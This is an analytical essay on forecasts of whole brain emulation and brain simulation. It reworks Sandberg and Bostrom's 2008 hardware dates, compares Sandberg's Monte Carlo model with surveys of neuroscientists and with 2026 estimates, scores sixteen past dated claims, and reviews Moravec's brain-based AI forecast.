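Most predicted dates for a complete mouse connectome came from people who hoped to build one or were paying for the work. Other researchers have estimated when someone might emulate a whole human brain. They were not running projects whose funding depended on the answer, and they showed enough of their reasoning for outsiders to check it. Their central estimates range from the late 2040s to about 2125.

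### A date from a hardware trend

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, was the first detailed attempt at a forecast. It followed a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft and warned that any dates would be very uncertain.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) lists levels of detail at which a copy of a brain could in principle work, from a few hundred mental modules (level 1) to the quantum states of molecules (level 11). Nobody knew how much detail was necessary. In an informal poll, most participants in the workshop behind the paper thought an emulation would need between level 4 and level 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels and splits each neuron into compartments, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment.

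For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom counted the elements in a human brain. They estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to update one element, and how often, and multiplied these numbers to get the total operations per second, $C$. They then worked out when a budget of $B$ dollars would buy a computer that fast. Suppose a dollar buys $M_0$ operations per second in the year $t_0$, and this amount grows tenfold every $D$ years. The date is then

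$$t = t_0 + D \log_{10}\frac{C}{B\,M_0}$$

The date depends on the logarithm of $C$, so a tenfold error in $C$ moves it by only $D$ years, about four to six on the trends they used. They therefore accepted rough estimates.

At level 4, their table has 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, and it gives the total as 10¹⁸ operations per second. From past prices of ordinary computers, they estimated that a dollar bought 2.33 million operations per second in 2007 and that a tenfold improvement took about 6.36 years. For a budget of a million dollars, the formula gives

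$$t = 2007 + 6.36 \log_{10}\frac{10^{18}}{10^6 \times 2.33 \times 10^6} \approx 2042.8$$

and their table has 2042. Supercomputers had been improving tenfold every 3.7 years, and on that trend the table has 2019. A "Manhattan project" with $1 billion could buy a thousand times as much computing, or three tenfold improvements. This brings the dates forward by 19.1 and 11.1 years, to 2023 on the slower trend and 2008 on the faster one.

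The last date, 2008, cannot be right. The roadmap came out that year, when the fastest supercomputer, Roadrunner, performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost about $100 million. At that price, $1 billion would have bought a hundredth of the required speed. The supercomputer dates appear to have been calculated as if Roadrunner had cost $1 million. The formula in the roadmap's appendix uses the real price and gives 2026 instead of 2019 for a $1 million computer.

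There is also a slip in the multiplication, since 10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000 is 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The table below corrects both.

| Budget and trend | Date in the roadmap | With Roadrunner's real price | With the multiplication corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, ordinary computers | 2042 | 2042 | 2049 |
| $1 million, supercomputers | 2019 | 2026 | 2030 |
| $1 billion, ordinary computers | 2023 | 2023 | 2030 |
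| $1 billion, supercomputers | 2008 | 2015 | 2019 |

The choice of level affects the forecast more than these errors do. On the slower trend, moving from level 4 to level 6 delays the million-dollar date from 2042 to 2087, and modeling single molecules (level 10) delays it to 2201.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human brain emulation "should be possible before mid-century", with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. This fits their table, in which a billion-dollar project on the slower trend could afford level 5 in about 2049.

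### How the hardware forecast turned out

In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier became the first officially ranked machine to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, which the rankings use. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* lists it at 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and 21 megawatts of power. A human brain uses about 12 watts.

Frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At a round $500 million, the roadmap's two formulas predict a machine of that speed in about 2016 and 2026. Frontier arrived between those dates, which is a good result for a forecast made 14 years ahead. The faster trend, a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, was too optimistic. On the same round figure, speed per dollar improved tenfold about every six years from Roadrunner to Frontier. Sandberg and Bostrom had taken the 3.7 years from a ranking of supercomputer speeds that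 did not include prices. Part of the growth in speed came from putting more processors into each machine, which also raises its price.

Even so, Frontier would be too slow to run a level 4 model of a human brain in real time. In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neurons would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which matches the corrected multiplication. He adds that the processors would still spend most of their time moving data, as in recent human-sized runs.

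Sandberg and Bostrom warned that memory capacity was growing faster than memory speed. The amount of memory a dollar could buy increased tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access times took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor. Their table counted only operations and bytes, so it could not account for this gap.

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (Igarashi et al., 2019) forecast that the supercomputers of the 2020s would be able to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole human brain. Igarashi's team had simulated 6 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, covering more than a third of the area of the human cortex. They estimated that adding the rest of the cortex and the cerebellum would take more than four times the computing resources, and they expected the supercomputers of the 2020s to be about 100 times as fast as K.

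If "realistic" refers to size and spikes, the forecast had come true by 2024 with the Digital Brain, and did again in 2026 with CerebroSim. It had a good basis, because the team had already simulated a large part of the cortex by the same method. But none of these runs was an emulation, and more computing power would not have made them one.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when an emulation would actually arrive, as well as when someone could afford the computer. He required four conditions:

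1. Computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain at the necessary level of detail.
2. Some project has the budget to buy that much computing.
3. A scanner can capture at least one human brain at that level.
4. Neuroscientists know how to turn the scan into a working model.

A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg drew the necessary level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5. The budget could be from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. For computing power, he fitted S-shaped curves to historical data, so that progress eventually levelled off.

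Serious research on scanning would start at some point in the following 30 years. Scanning would then take about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. Learning to interpret the scans would start at the same time, but Sandberg gave its duration a standard deviation of 30 years. An emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

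For example, suppose research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, interpretation takes 35 years, and a big enough computer becomes affordable in 2050. Scanning is ready in 2042 and interpretation in 2065, so the emulation arrives in 2065.

Emulation can't happen until its slowest prerequisite is ready, which pushes the date back further than people tend to expect. If three independent prerequisites each have a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three will be ready by then is 12.5 per cent. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model because scanning and interpretation share a starting date and so tend to be early or late together.

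Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrived at all, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. He pointed out that the bottleneck affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, emulations of small animals will show that the method works long before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could arrive suddenly after decades of little apparent progress.

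The median is less solid than it looks, as Sandberg's appendices make clear.

| Curve fitted to computing power | Median date, if an emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential, main data | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | Not given |

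Sandberg wrote that the alternatives "do not change the conclusions drastically", but the exponential curve moves the median 51 years later. Although this curve has no upper limit, its dates are later because it follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

The medians also leave out the runs that never succeed. If we count those runs, the main version reaches a 50 per cent chance around 2070, and the version with older data never reaches it. Sandberg told readers not to treat the failure rates as serious estimates. He also left out the possibility that emulation is impossible for some other reason, which he thought nobody could quantify.

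The weakest input is the time needed to interpret scans. Sandberg regarded scanning as engineering, so he could compare it with the Human Genome Project, which took about a decade. He had no such comparison for interpretation. Researchers would have to learn a lot about the problem before they could tell which past projects it resembled, so the reference class, he wrote, would appear "too late to be useful". A wide bell curve reflects this uncertainty, but its centre and width are still guesses. Sandberg described the whole model as mostly a combination of his own prior guesses.

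### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey that asked neuroscientists when they expected whole brain emulation. In 2024 the researchers emailed specialists in the physical basis of memory and presenters at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, from about 12 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second. The invitation did not mention emulation, which reduces the risk that enthusiasts for it were more likely to reply.

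For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that a whole brain emulation would exist.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures are medians, and the human ones are coarse because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200.

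The median neuroscientist surveyed gave a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075, whereas more than half of Sandberg's scenarios had produced one by then, even with failed scenarios included in the total. Part of the gap may come from the definition. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a model whose behaviour would be "indistinguishable" from that of the particular brain it copied. The 2008 roadmap had listed several possible standards, including an emulation with the normal behaviour and learning ability of its species and, more strictly, one that resembled one individual more than any other and kept most of that individual's memories. Sandberg's median is not tied to any one of these standards.

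Some of the survey's answers also seem inconsistent. Respondents considered a case in which researchers had a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings from its cells. Their median probability that an emulation could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 62 per cent. Yet the median respondent was 90 per cent confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. Medians from separate questions need not agree exactly, and someone might emulate a brain by another method. But some respondents commented that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear, so they may have been thinking of something easier when they gave their dates.

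It is unclear whether the model or the survey is more reliable. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong draws several lessons from five case studies, including that models are superior to expert judgement. That would favour the model's date of 2064 over the survey's 2125. But Sandberg used his own judgement to estimate how long it would take to interpret scans, so his model only partly avoids relying on expert judgement. The survey at least collected many people's guesses about how long that would take.

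### Dates from 2026

In his essay, Schons gives earlier dates than either. He expects that someone could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years (by 2029 to 2034). If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s.

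Schons calls these dates optimistic and says his error bars are wide. Costs could easily be ten times greater, and the delays could be ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human brain. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. Even the late 2090s is earlier than the neuroscientists' median, but Schons is predicting something easier. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories or personality.

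Schons is less detached than Sandberg or the surveyed neuroscientists, since he argues for investing about $100 million in the first stage and his consultancy works on biotechnology and AI. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, and the best optical methods now manage about 20 million. He expects researchers to infer the missing activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, which nobody has demonstrated and which he calls speculative. The mouse date is also tight because, according to the MIT McGovern Institute, researchers expect that mapping a mouse brain alone will take another 10 to 15 years.

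A 2026 memo on AI safety strategy, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, accepts Schons's dates if progress in AI stalls. Its author doesn't expect a stall, and predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or AGI) within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Emulation would then come after AGI, probably by more than a few months and perhaps by several years.

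The delay comes from steps that researchers could not skip, however intelligent they were. To learn how neurons change over time, they would have to grow them in dishes for one to three months before running experiments. They would then scan and emulate at least one mouse, check its behaviour, and repeat the work if something was wrong. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another two to four months. The memo estimates a total of about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

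Computing plays a small part in this estimate. The memo follows Zanichelli and colleagues in putting the requirement for neurons with five compartments each at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The 2008 roadmap assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron at the same level of detail, so its figure was 10²². If five compartments are enough, the largest computers can already nearly meet the requirement for level 5. If they aren't, the 2008 figure could be closer to the truth, and no experiment has settled whether five are enough.

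Schons is more sceptical about help from AI. He thinks it will speed up some steps enormously, but that these gains won't compound across a long chain of physical work that can fail at dozens of points. He agrees with the memo that tissue takes time to process, but disagrees about how much of the remaining delay is thinking, which AI could do faster. If the memo is right about both AGI and the delay after it, a human emulation could be possible in the late 2030s or early 2040s, earlier than Schons's optimistic date. Someone would still have to spend billions of dollars on it when, according to the memo, ordinary AI would do the same work far more cheaply.

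Another survey gives some support to the expected order. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists about computers capable of subjective experience. Respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of it in principle, but expected AI built by machine learning to become capable of it first. However, the question was about consciousness, and Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously.

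### What a conditional forecast commits its author to

Armstrong and Sotala use the 2008 roadmap as their example of a plan rather than a dated prediction. On their reading, Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that scanning a brain and simulating the scan would work, but did not predict that anyone would do it.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap rests on several stated assumptions, including scale separation. This is the assumption that below some level of detail, the finer workings of the brain stop affecting the larger ones, so a model can leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if researchers showed that no such level exists. The roadmap would also be wrong if a team met all its conditions and the resulting model still failed to behave like a brain. If no emulation exists by 2050 because nobody funded one, that alone won't refute the roadmap.

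The years in their hardware tables are an even weaker commitment because each is only an earliest date. Only an earlier emulation with the same budget and level of detail could prove one wrong. A reader who treats 2042 as the expected date has to assume that the scanning, neuroscience and funding will all be ready by then.

Schons's date for a human brain emulation depends on success with a small brain, which depends on about $100 million of investment. If the money arrives and nobody has a well-tested emulation of a small brain by 2034, his first estimate will have failed, and his dates for the mouse and the human will go untested. If the money never arrives, none of the three dates will be tested. The small-brain date is therefore the most useful one to track, and it would be easier to score if Schons had also said how likely he thinks the investment is.

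The memo makes a stronger claim because it gives dates for both the condition and what follows. If there is no AGI by 2046, its forecast for the condition will have failed, whatever has happened with brain emulation.

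## What separates the forecasts that failed from those that held

By December 2026, sixteen dated claims about brains had come due. Five held, one came true about three years late, and the other ten failed at least in part. The table leaves out forecasts that have not yet come due, such as Schons's, and statements too vague to be proved wrong, such as the 2012 prediction of one cell "or even the whole brain".

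| Claim | Made | Promised | Verdict | Slip by December 2026 | Type | Speaker's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column of rat cortex (Markram) | 2006 | 2008 | Held | None | Scaling | Ran the project |
| Computer with 10¹⁸ operations a second for about $500 million (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 2008 | 2016 to 2026 | Held in 2022 | None | Scaling | None |
| Six computing platforms (Human Brain Project) | 2013 | 2016 | Held | None | Scaling | Held the grant |
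| Map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain (MICrONS) | 2016 | 2021 | Held for a first version | None | Scaling | Ran the programme |
| Human-sized spiking simulation (Igarashi) | 2019 | 2020s | Held by 2024 | None | Scaling | Built the software |
| Map of the fly's nervous system (Janelia) | 2020 | 2022 | Late | About 3 years | Scaling | Ran the project |
| Human-sized network in real time (Izhikevich) | After 2005 | 2016 | Missed | 10 years, open | Scaling | Built the model |
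| Human-scale simulation in near real time (Modha) | 2009 | 2019 | Size early, speed late or missed | 3 years, or 7 and open | Scaling | Ran the project |
| Human brain (Markram's talk) | 2009 | 2019 | Missed | 7 years, open | Disputed | Ran the project |
| Rat brain (Markram to Kushner) | 2010 | 2013 | Missed | 13 years, open | Disputed | Ran the project |
| Rodent brain (Markram's chart) | 2012 | 2014 | Missed | 12 years, open | Disputed | Competing for €1 billion |
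| Human brain (Markram's chart) | 2012 | 2023 | Missed | 3 years, open | Disputed | Competing for €1 billion |
| Mouse brain (Markram to Hutton) | 2014 | 2018 | Missed | 8 years, open | Disputed | Ran the project |
| Worm simulation (Dalrymple) | 2011 | 2014, or 2020 at the latest | Missed | 12 or almost 7 years, open | Understanding | Ran the project |
| Worm simulation (Kaufman) | 2011 | About 2021 | Missed | 5 years, open | Understanding | None |
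| Human-like algorithms from brain data (MICrONS) | 2015 | 2021 | Missed | 5 years, open | Understanding | Ran the programme |

A forecast's type depends on whether somebody had already done the same thing on a smaller scale. Markram's five whole-brain claims can't be clearly classified this way. His team had finished a column of rat cortex, so simulating a whole brain could look like the same task on a larger scale. But the team had not shown that its method worked for the less orderly regions outside the cortex.

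### Known methods and missing discoveries

All five claims that held were scaling-bound, as was the one that came true late. None of the three understanding-bound claims held. Much of the success was in mapping. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) credits two decades of progress in synapse-level maps to better imaging and computer science. Planners can extrapolate steady improvements of this kind.

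Izhikevich and Modha were both predicting the speed of a network that programmers already knew how to build, so the type of milestone doesn't explain their misses. They relied on the trend in processor speed, but moving data between memory and processors turned out to be the harder limit. A known method therefore makes a date predictable only if the forecaster extends the trend in the resource that most limits progress. Markram's chart had the same weakness because it left out biological data.

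It is hard to say whether Markram's whole-brain claims failed for lack of a discovery or only for lack of data. Carboncopies thinks the main bottleneck in emulation has moved from collecting data to building and validating models. But *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes models as still "severely data-constrained", with few cases where researchers have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. If data are the obstacle, enough money and time might have made Markram's plan work, and his claims should count as scaling-bound. The scaling-bound record would then fall from five successes in eight claims to five in thirteen.

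### What the speaker stood to gain

Fourteen of the sixteen claims, including four of the five that held, came from people who were running the project or had built the model. Of the two claims from people without such a stake, Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware estimate held and Kaufman's worm forecast failed, although he doubted that anyone would upload a person this century.

In three cases, the same people made one promise that held and another that failed. IARPA wanted a map and better algorithms from one programme but got only the map. The Human Brain Project delivered its platforms but not a simulated brain. Markram met his date for the column but missed every date for a whole brain. A general tendency to exaggerate would have affected both promises in each pair, so it can't explain why only one failed. However, a simulated human brain attracted far more money and attention than a software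 platform, so there was more reason to exaggerate about the brain.

A forecaster's stake in the outcome may do more to explain how early the dates were. When engineers already know the steps, a colleague can object that a schedule is too short. When a milestone depends on a discovery, there is no schedule to check, so an ambitious speaker can pick a convenient year. Markram and Dalrymple each had both a large stake and a milestone that nobody knew how to schedule, so we can't tell from their records which mattered more. Kaufman made a bad forecast of this kind without a stake, so a stake isn't required, but we can't tell from one case how much a stake adds.

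### Wording that allows several readings

Asterisk described the Human Brain Project as having "ambitious yet vague goals". Markram's dated claims fail on any reasonable reading, so vagueness cannot explain why the project produced no simulated brain. The vaguest goal, to emulate the brain's abilities "ultimately", has no deadline, so nobody can call it late.

Loose wording mostly turns misses into arguable successes. In 2009 IBM called a simulation "near-real-time" although it ran at least 83 times slower than a brain. If Modha's forecast used the term that way, the Digital Brain, which ran at a similar speed, fulfilled it in 2022, and he was only three years off. In the ordinary sense of the term, the milestone has not been reached. Igarashi's forecast held because "realistic" can refer to size and spikes alone. A generous judge could even accept the worm model BAAIWorm under Kaufman's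 original wording.

Vague wording may itself come from missing understanding. Janelia's staff could define a finished map because they could count neurons, whereas Dalrymple declined to define a "complete functional" worm. People who don't know how something works often can't say what would count as reproducing it, so vague wording and missing understanding tend to explain the same failures. The MICrONS algorithms help a little to separate the two explanations, because IARPA set a test for each phase, which made this goal more definite than most, and the programme still produced nothing close to human-like learning.

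### Evidence from other large projects

Other fields have much longer records of missed plans. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28 per cent across all projects and 45 per cent for railways.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had already proposed an explanation in 1993, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. People tend to treat each problem as unique and so take the inside view, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman had seen this in a team writing a school curriculum. According to Summarist's *The Outside View*, the team expected to finish in two years, then learned that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

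In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts to both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Planners with optimism bias believe their estimates, while those who misrepresent strategically skew them to get a project approved. Both can produce the same numbers, so distinguishing them requires evidence of what the planner believed. Markram was bolder in conversation with Hutton than in public, which suggests honest optimism. Frégnac describes colleagues who joined the Human Brain Project without believing its promises, which suggests something closer to strategic misrepresentation, although they mostly kept quiet while others made the claims.

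Reference class forecasting, a formal version of the outside view, is meant to correct both. Planners use past overruns to adjust a new estimate to an acceptable level of risk. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the first practical use, in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh that planners had estimated at £320 million. Raising the budget by a quarter, to £400 million, was supposed to leave a 20 per cent risk of overrun. British government guidance on transport projects now requires such adjustments, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018).

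Other specialists dispute the evidence behind this. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui as writing that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main causes. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the data are also flawed and that the results come from the method. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and their co-authors had accused the critics of mixing inconsistent baselines and leaving out outliers in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018). The choice of baseline also matters for brain-simulation forecasts. Markram's simulated human brain is seven years late by his first date and three by his second.

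For a forecaster, the dispute over data matters more than the dispute over causes. Adjusting for past overruns works whether planners were deluded, dishonest or unlucky, as long as the overruns are real and the new project resembles the old ones.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that the outside view should help most with new kinds of project, because optimism is likely to be greatest there. But Sandberg found that nobody could tell which past projects resembled the interpretation of brain scans. Adding the railway figure of 45 per cent to Markram's ten years moves his date from 2019 to early 2024, which also passed without a simulated human brain. The share of curriculum teams that never finished is a more useful warning, since ten of the sixteen claims in the table are still wholly or partly open.

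A forecaster with no reference class can still use the problem's own history. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every yearly chance of success as equally likely. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success in the next $m$ years is

$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

In 2011 the worm's wiring diagram had been available for 25 years. The rule gives about a 10 per cent chance of a working simulation within three years and 24 per cent within eight. Dalrymple gave 76 and 99.8 per cent for roughly the same periods. The rule ignores new tools and extra effort, so he had grounds for a higher estimate, but he needed a good reason for such a large difference.

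### How much sixteen claims can show

Many of the claims overlap. Markram made five of them about whole brains, Dalrymple and Kaufman forecast the same worm, and Izhikevich and Modha forecast much the same simulation. If we count each of these groups once, ten cases remain, seven of them scaling-bound, and all five successes fall among the seven. If the type of milestone made no difference, the chance of this would be

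$$\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{21}{252} \approx 8\%$$

Treating Markram's brain-simulation forecast as scaling-bound raises the figure to 22 per cent. The pattern is suggestive, but it would be weak evidence without the reasons for expecting it.

Funding separates the forecasts that failed from those that held almost as well. Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and MICrONS had money for the promises they kept, and the two successful hardware forecasts relied on supercomputers that governments were going to buy anyway. Nobody had committed the amount Markram thought a human brain would cost, or the $1 million Dalrymple wanted for the worm. The main exceptions failed despite having funding. IARPA paid for the MICrONS algorithms, and Blue Brain pursued the rat brain for years on a steady budget.

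The sample is also biased towards failure, because the Human Brain Project and the unfinished worm simulation are famous for what they didn't achieve. Suppose half of 100 forecasts fail, and writers remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They would remember 25 failures and 5 successes, and conclude that 83 per cent of forecasts fail. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often brain forecasts fail in general.

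People can also pick precedents that succeeded. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) cites the Human Genome Project and the American BRAIN Initiative as having exceeded their goals ahead of schedule, then calls a coarse twin of a mouse brain feasible within five years. A sequencing project is a good precedent for mapping a mouse brain, but a twin must also simulate the brain's activity, and sequencing is a poor precedent for that.

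A 2014 book of essays on the future of neuroscience is a fairer sample, because it was published before anyone knew the results. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) checks how the plans in it turned out. The Allen Institute had planned to catalogue the brain's cell types and connections and to record how neurons respond to images, and it delivered the data. The Human Brain Project also had a chapter, but it did not deliver its simulations. Mineault concludes that projects with a detailed roadmap, a budget and an organisation behind them can generally reach their goals. This agrees with the table, but many of the essays came from people planning large data projects, so the book can't be used to estimate a general failure rate either.

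Some people did foresee the trouble. In the book's afterword, Christof Koch and Gary Marcus imagined a visitor from 2064 describing how the field had lost public support in the 2020s because its simulations were inaccurate. The real backlash had already begun when the book came out.

### Are emulation's milestones clearer than AI's?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that whole brain emulation "offers clearer measurable milestones" than AI, whose capability benchmarks they call ambiguous. Their examples of milestones are scanning resolution and simulation speed.

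Both are easy to measure, but they are properties of the equipment. A randomly wired network that runs twice as fast is no closer to reproducing a particular person's brain. The less a milestone has to do with equipment, the harder it is to tell when it has been met. Judges could agree fairly easily on when Janelia released its fly map, although many of the connections still need proofreading. But they could date the first simulation of a human brain to 2005, 2022 or some future year, depending on the criterion.

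AI benchmarks also produce clear numbers. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Forecasts of such scores are as easy to check as forecasts of a scanner's resolution. But they object that a high score may not reflect general ability. A high neuron count in a brain simulation has the same defect.

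Emulation does have one advantage, because the copy can be compared with an original. Kaufman's worm test would check whether each model behaves like the particular worm it was based on. Nobody has run the test, so the review's claim is a better description of what emulation's milestones could be than of what they have been.

### Scoring Stanford's digital twin in advance

Stanford University plans to train its digital twin of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years, The Transmitter reported on 2 November 2026. That is about 140 hours per person and about 54 hours of imaging a week. Stanford would not disclose how much the donors, Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and Clara Wu Tsai, gave, so outsiders can't check whether the budget would cover the plan. Nine days later, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*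 (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants.

The participants will use two kinds of scanner in turn. A powerful MRI machine locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but blurs its timing. A helmet that senses the brain's magnetic fields records timing to the millisecond but locates the source poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life to a single model.

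The promise combines several types of milestone. Collecting the data is scaling-bound, and predicting scans mostly is too, since Meta already has a model that does it. The institute also hopes that combining the two kinds of recording will yield a model of even higher resolution, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". It calls this a hypothesis, and achieving it would be much closer to a discovery than to a scaling milestone. The same is true of another aim that Chan reports, predicting where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. Stanford's closest precedent is a model of the mouse visual cortex, which Stanford Medicine (2025) says can predict responses to kinds of images it was not trained on. But that model was trained on recordings of individual neurons, which the human scanners can't make.

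"Digital twin" is as loosely defined as "brain simulation". University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* reserves the term for a model of one specific person that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) used it in March for a general model that predicts brain activity. By Meta's usage, a digital twin already existed when Stanford announced its project, but a model trained on 100 people might never meet Warwick's definition.

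| Part of the promise | What Stanford should fix now |
|---|---|
| 14,000 hours of data | The start date, what counts as a usable hour, and yearly targets |
| A model that predicts brain activity | A release date, the people and tasks kept out of training, and a pass mark |
| Resolution that rivals invasive recordings | Which electrode recordings will serve as the test, and who will hold them |
| Effects of disturbing the brain | Predictions published before the experiments |
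| A "digital twin" | Whether it must match one person, and how often it must be updated |

The institute already plans to test the model on conditions kept out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. It could turn these comparisons into a pass mark. Let $r$ be the correlation between the model's predictions and new recordings, $r_0$ the correlation for the best existing model, and $r_{\max}$ the highest correlation that noise allows. The share of the possible improvement that Stanford achieves is then

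$$G = \frac{r^2 - r_0^2}{r_{\max}^2 - r_0^2}$$

For example, if the existing model reaches 0.4, Stanford's reaches 0.5 and the limit is 0.71, then $G$ is about 26 per cent. A usable criterion might require $G$ to reach at least 50 per cent by the end of 2032 on ten new people and three new tasks, with an outside laboratory holding the recordings and running the test. Setting these numbers before the results are in matters more than their exact values.

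Stanford could also publish probabilities for each part, collected anonymously from the researchers who will do the work. The table of past claims offers a rough check on the data collection schedule. Data collection will end in late 2031 if it stays on schedule, or in mid-2036 if it overruns as much as Janelia's fly map, which took about 1.9 times as long as planned. The table can't be used to estimate dates for the parts that need a discovery, because none of the comparable claims has come true yet.

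## AI forecasts that used the brain as a yardstick

Some AI researchers have used the brain to forecast AI without trying to copy the brain itself. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, worked out when a computer that powerful would be affordable, and expected AI to match people at about that time. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar comparison for brain emulation in a 2008 hardware table, but people forecasting AI also have to assume that researchers with enough computing power will soon find the right programs. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra made the best-known AI forecasts of this kind.

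### Moravec and the retina

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robots already ran programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take

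$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

Ten years earlier, he had put the figure at $10^{13}$. Both estimates scale up from the retina to the brain by volume. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have made the 1998 estimate 100 times smaller.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess with about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain. Moravec thought this was consistent with his estimate, because Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so almost any estimate could have seemed to fit.

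The computing power that $1,000 could buy was doubling every 12 to 18 months. Moravec concluded that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030, and that supercomputers would exceed it within a decade. Both forecasts were about right. In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner exceeded his estimate for the brain tenfold. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about $10^{14}$ operations a second. Its launch price, which doesn't include the rest of the computer, was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money.

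He was less definite about when AI would match people. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water and chess was going under, while social interaction and hand-eye coordination were the peaks. At the current rate, he expected computers to match people even at those within half a century, by about 2048.

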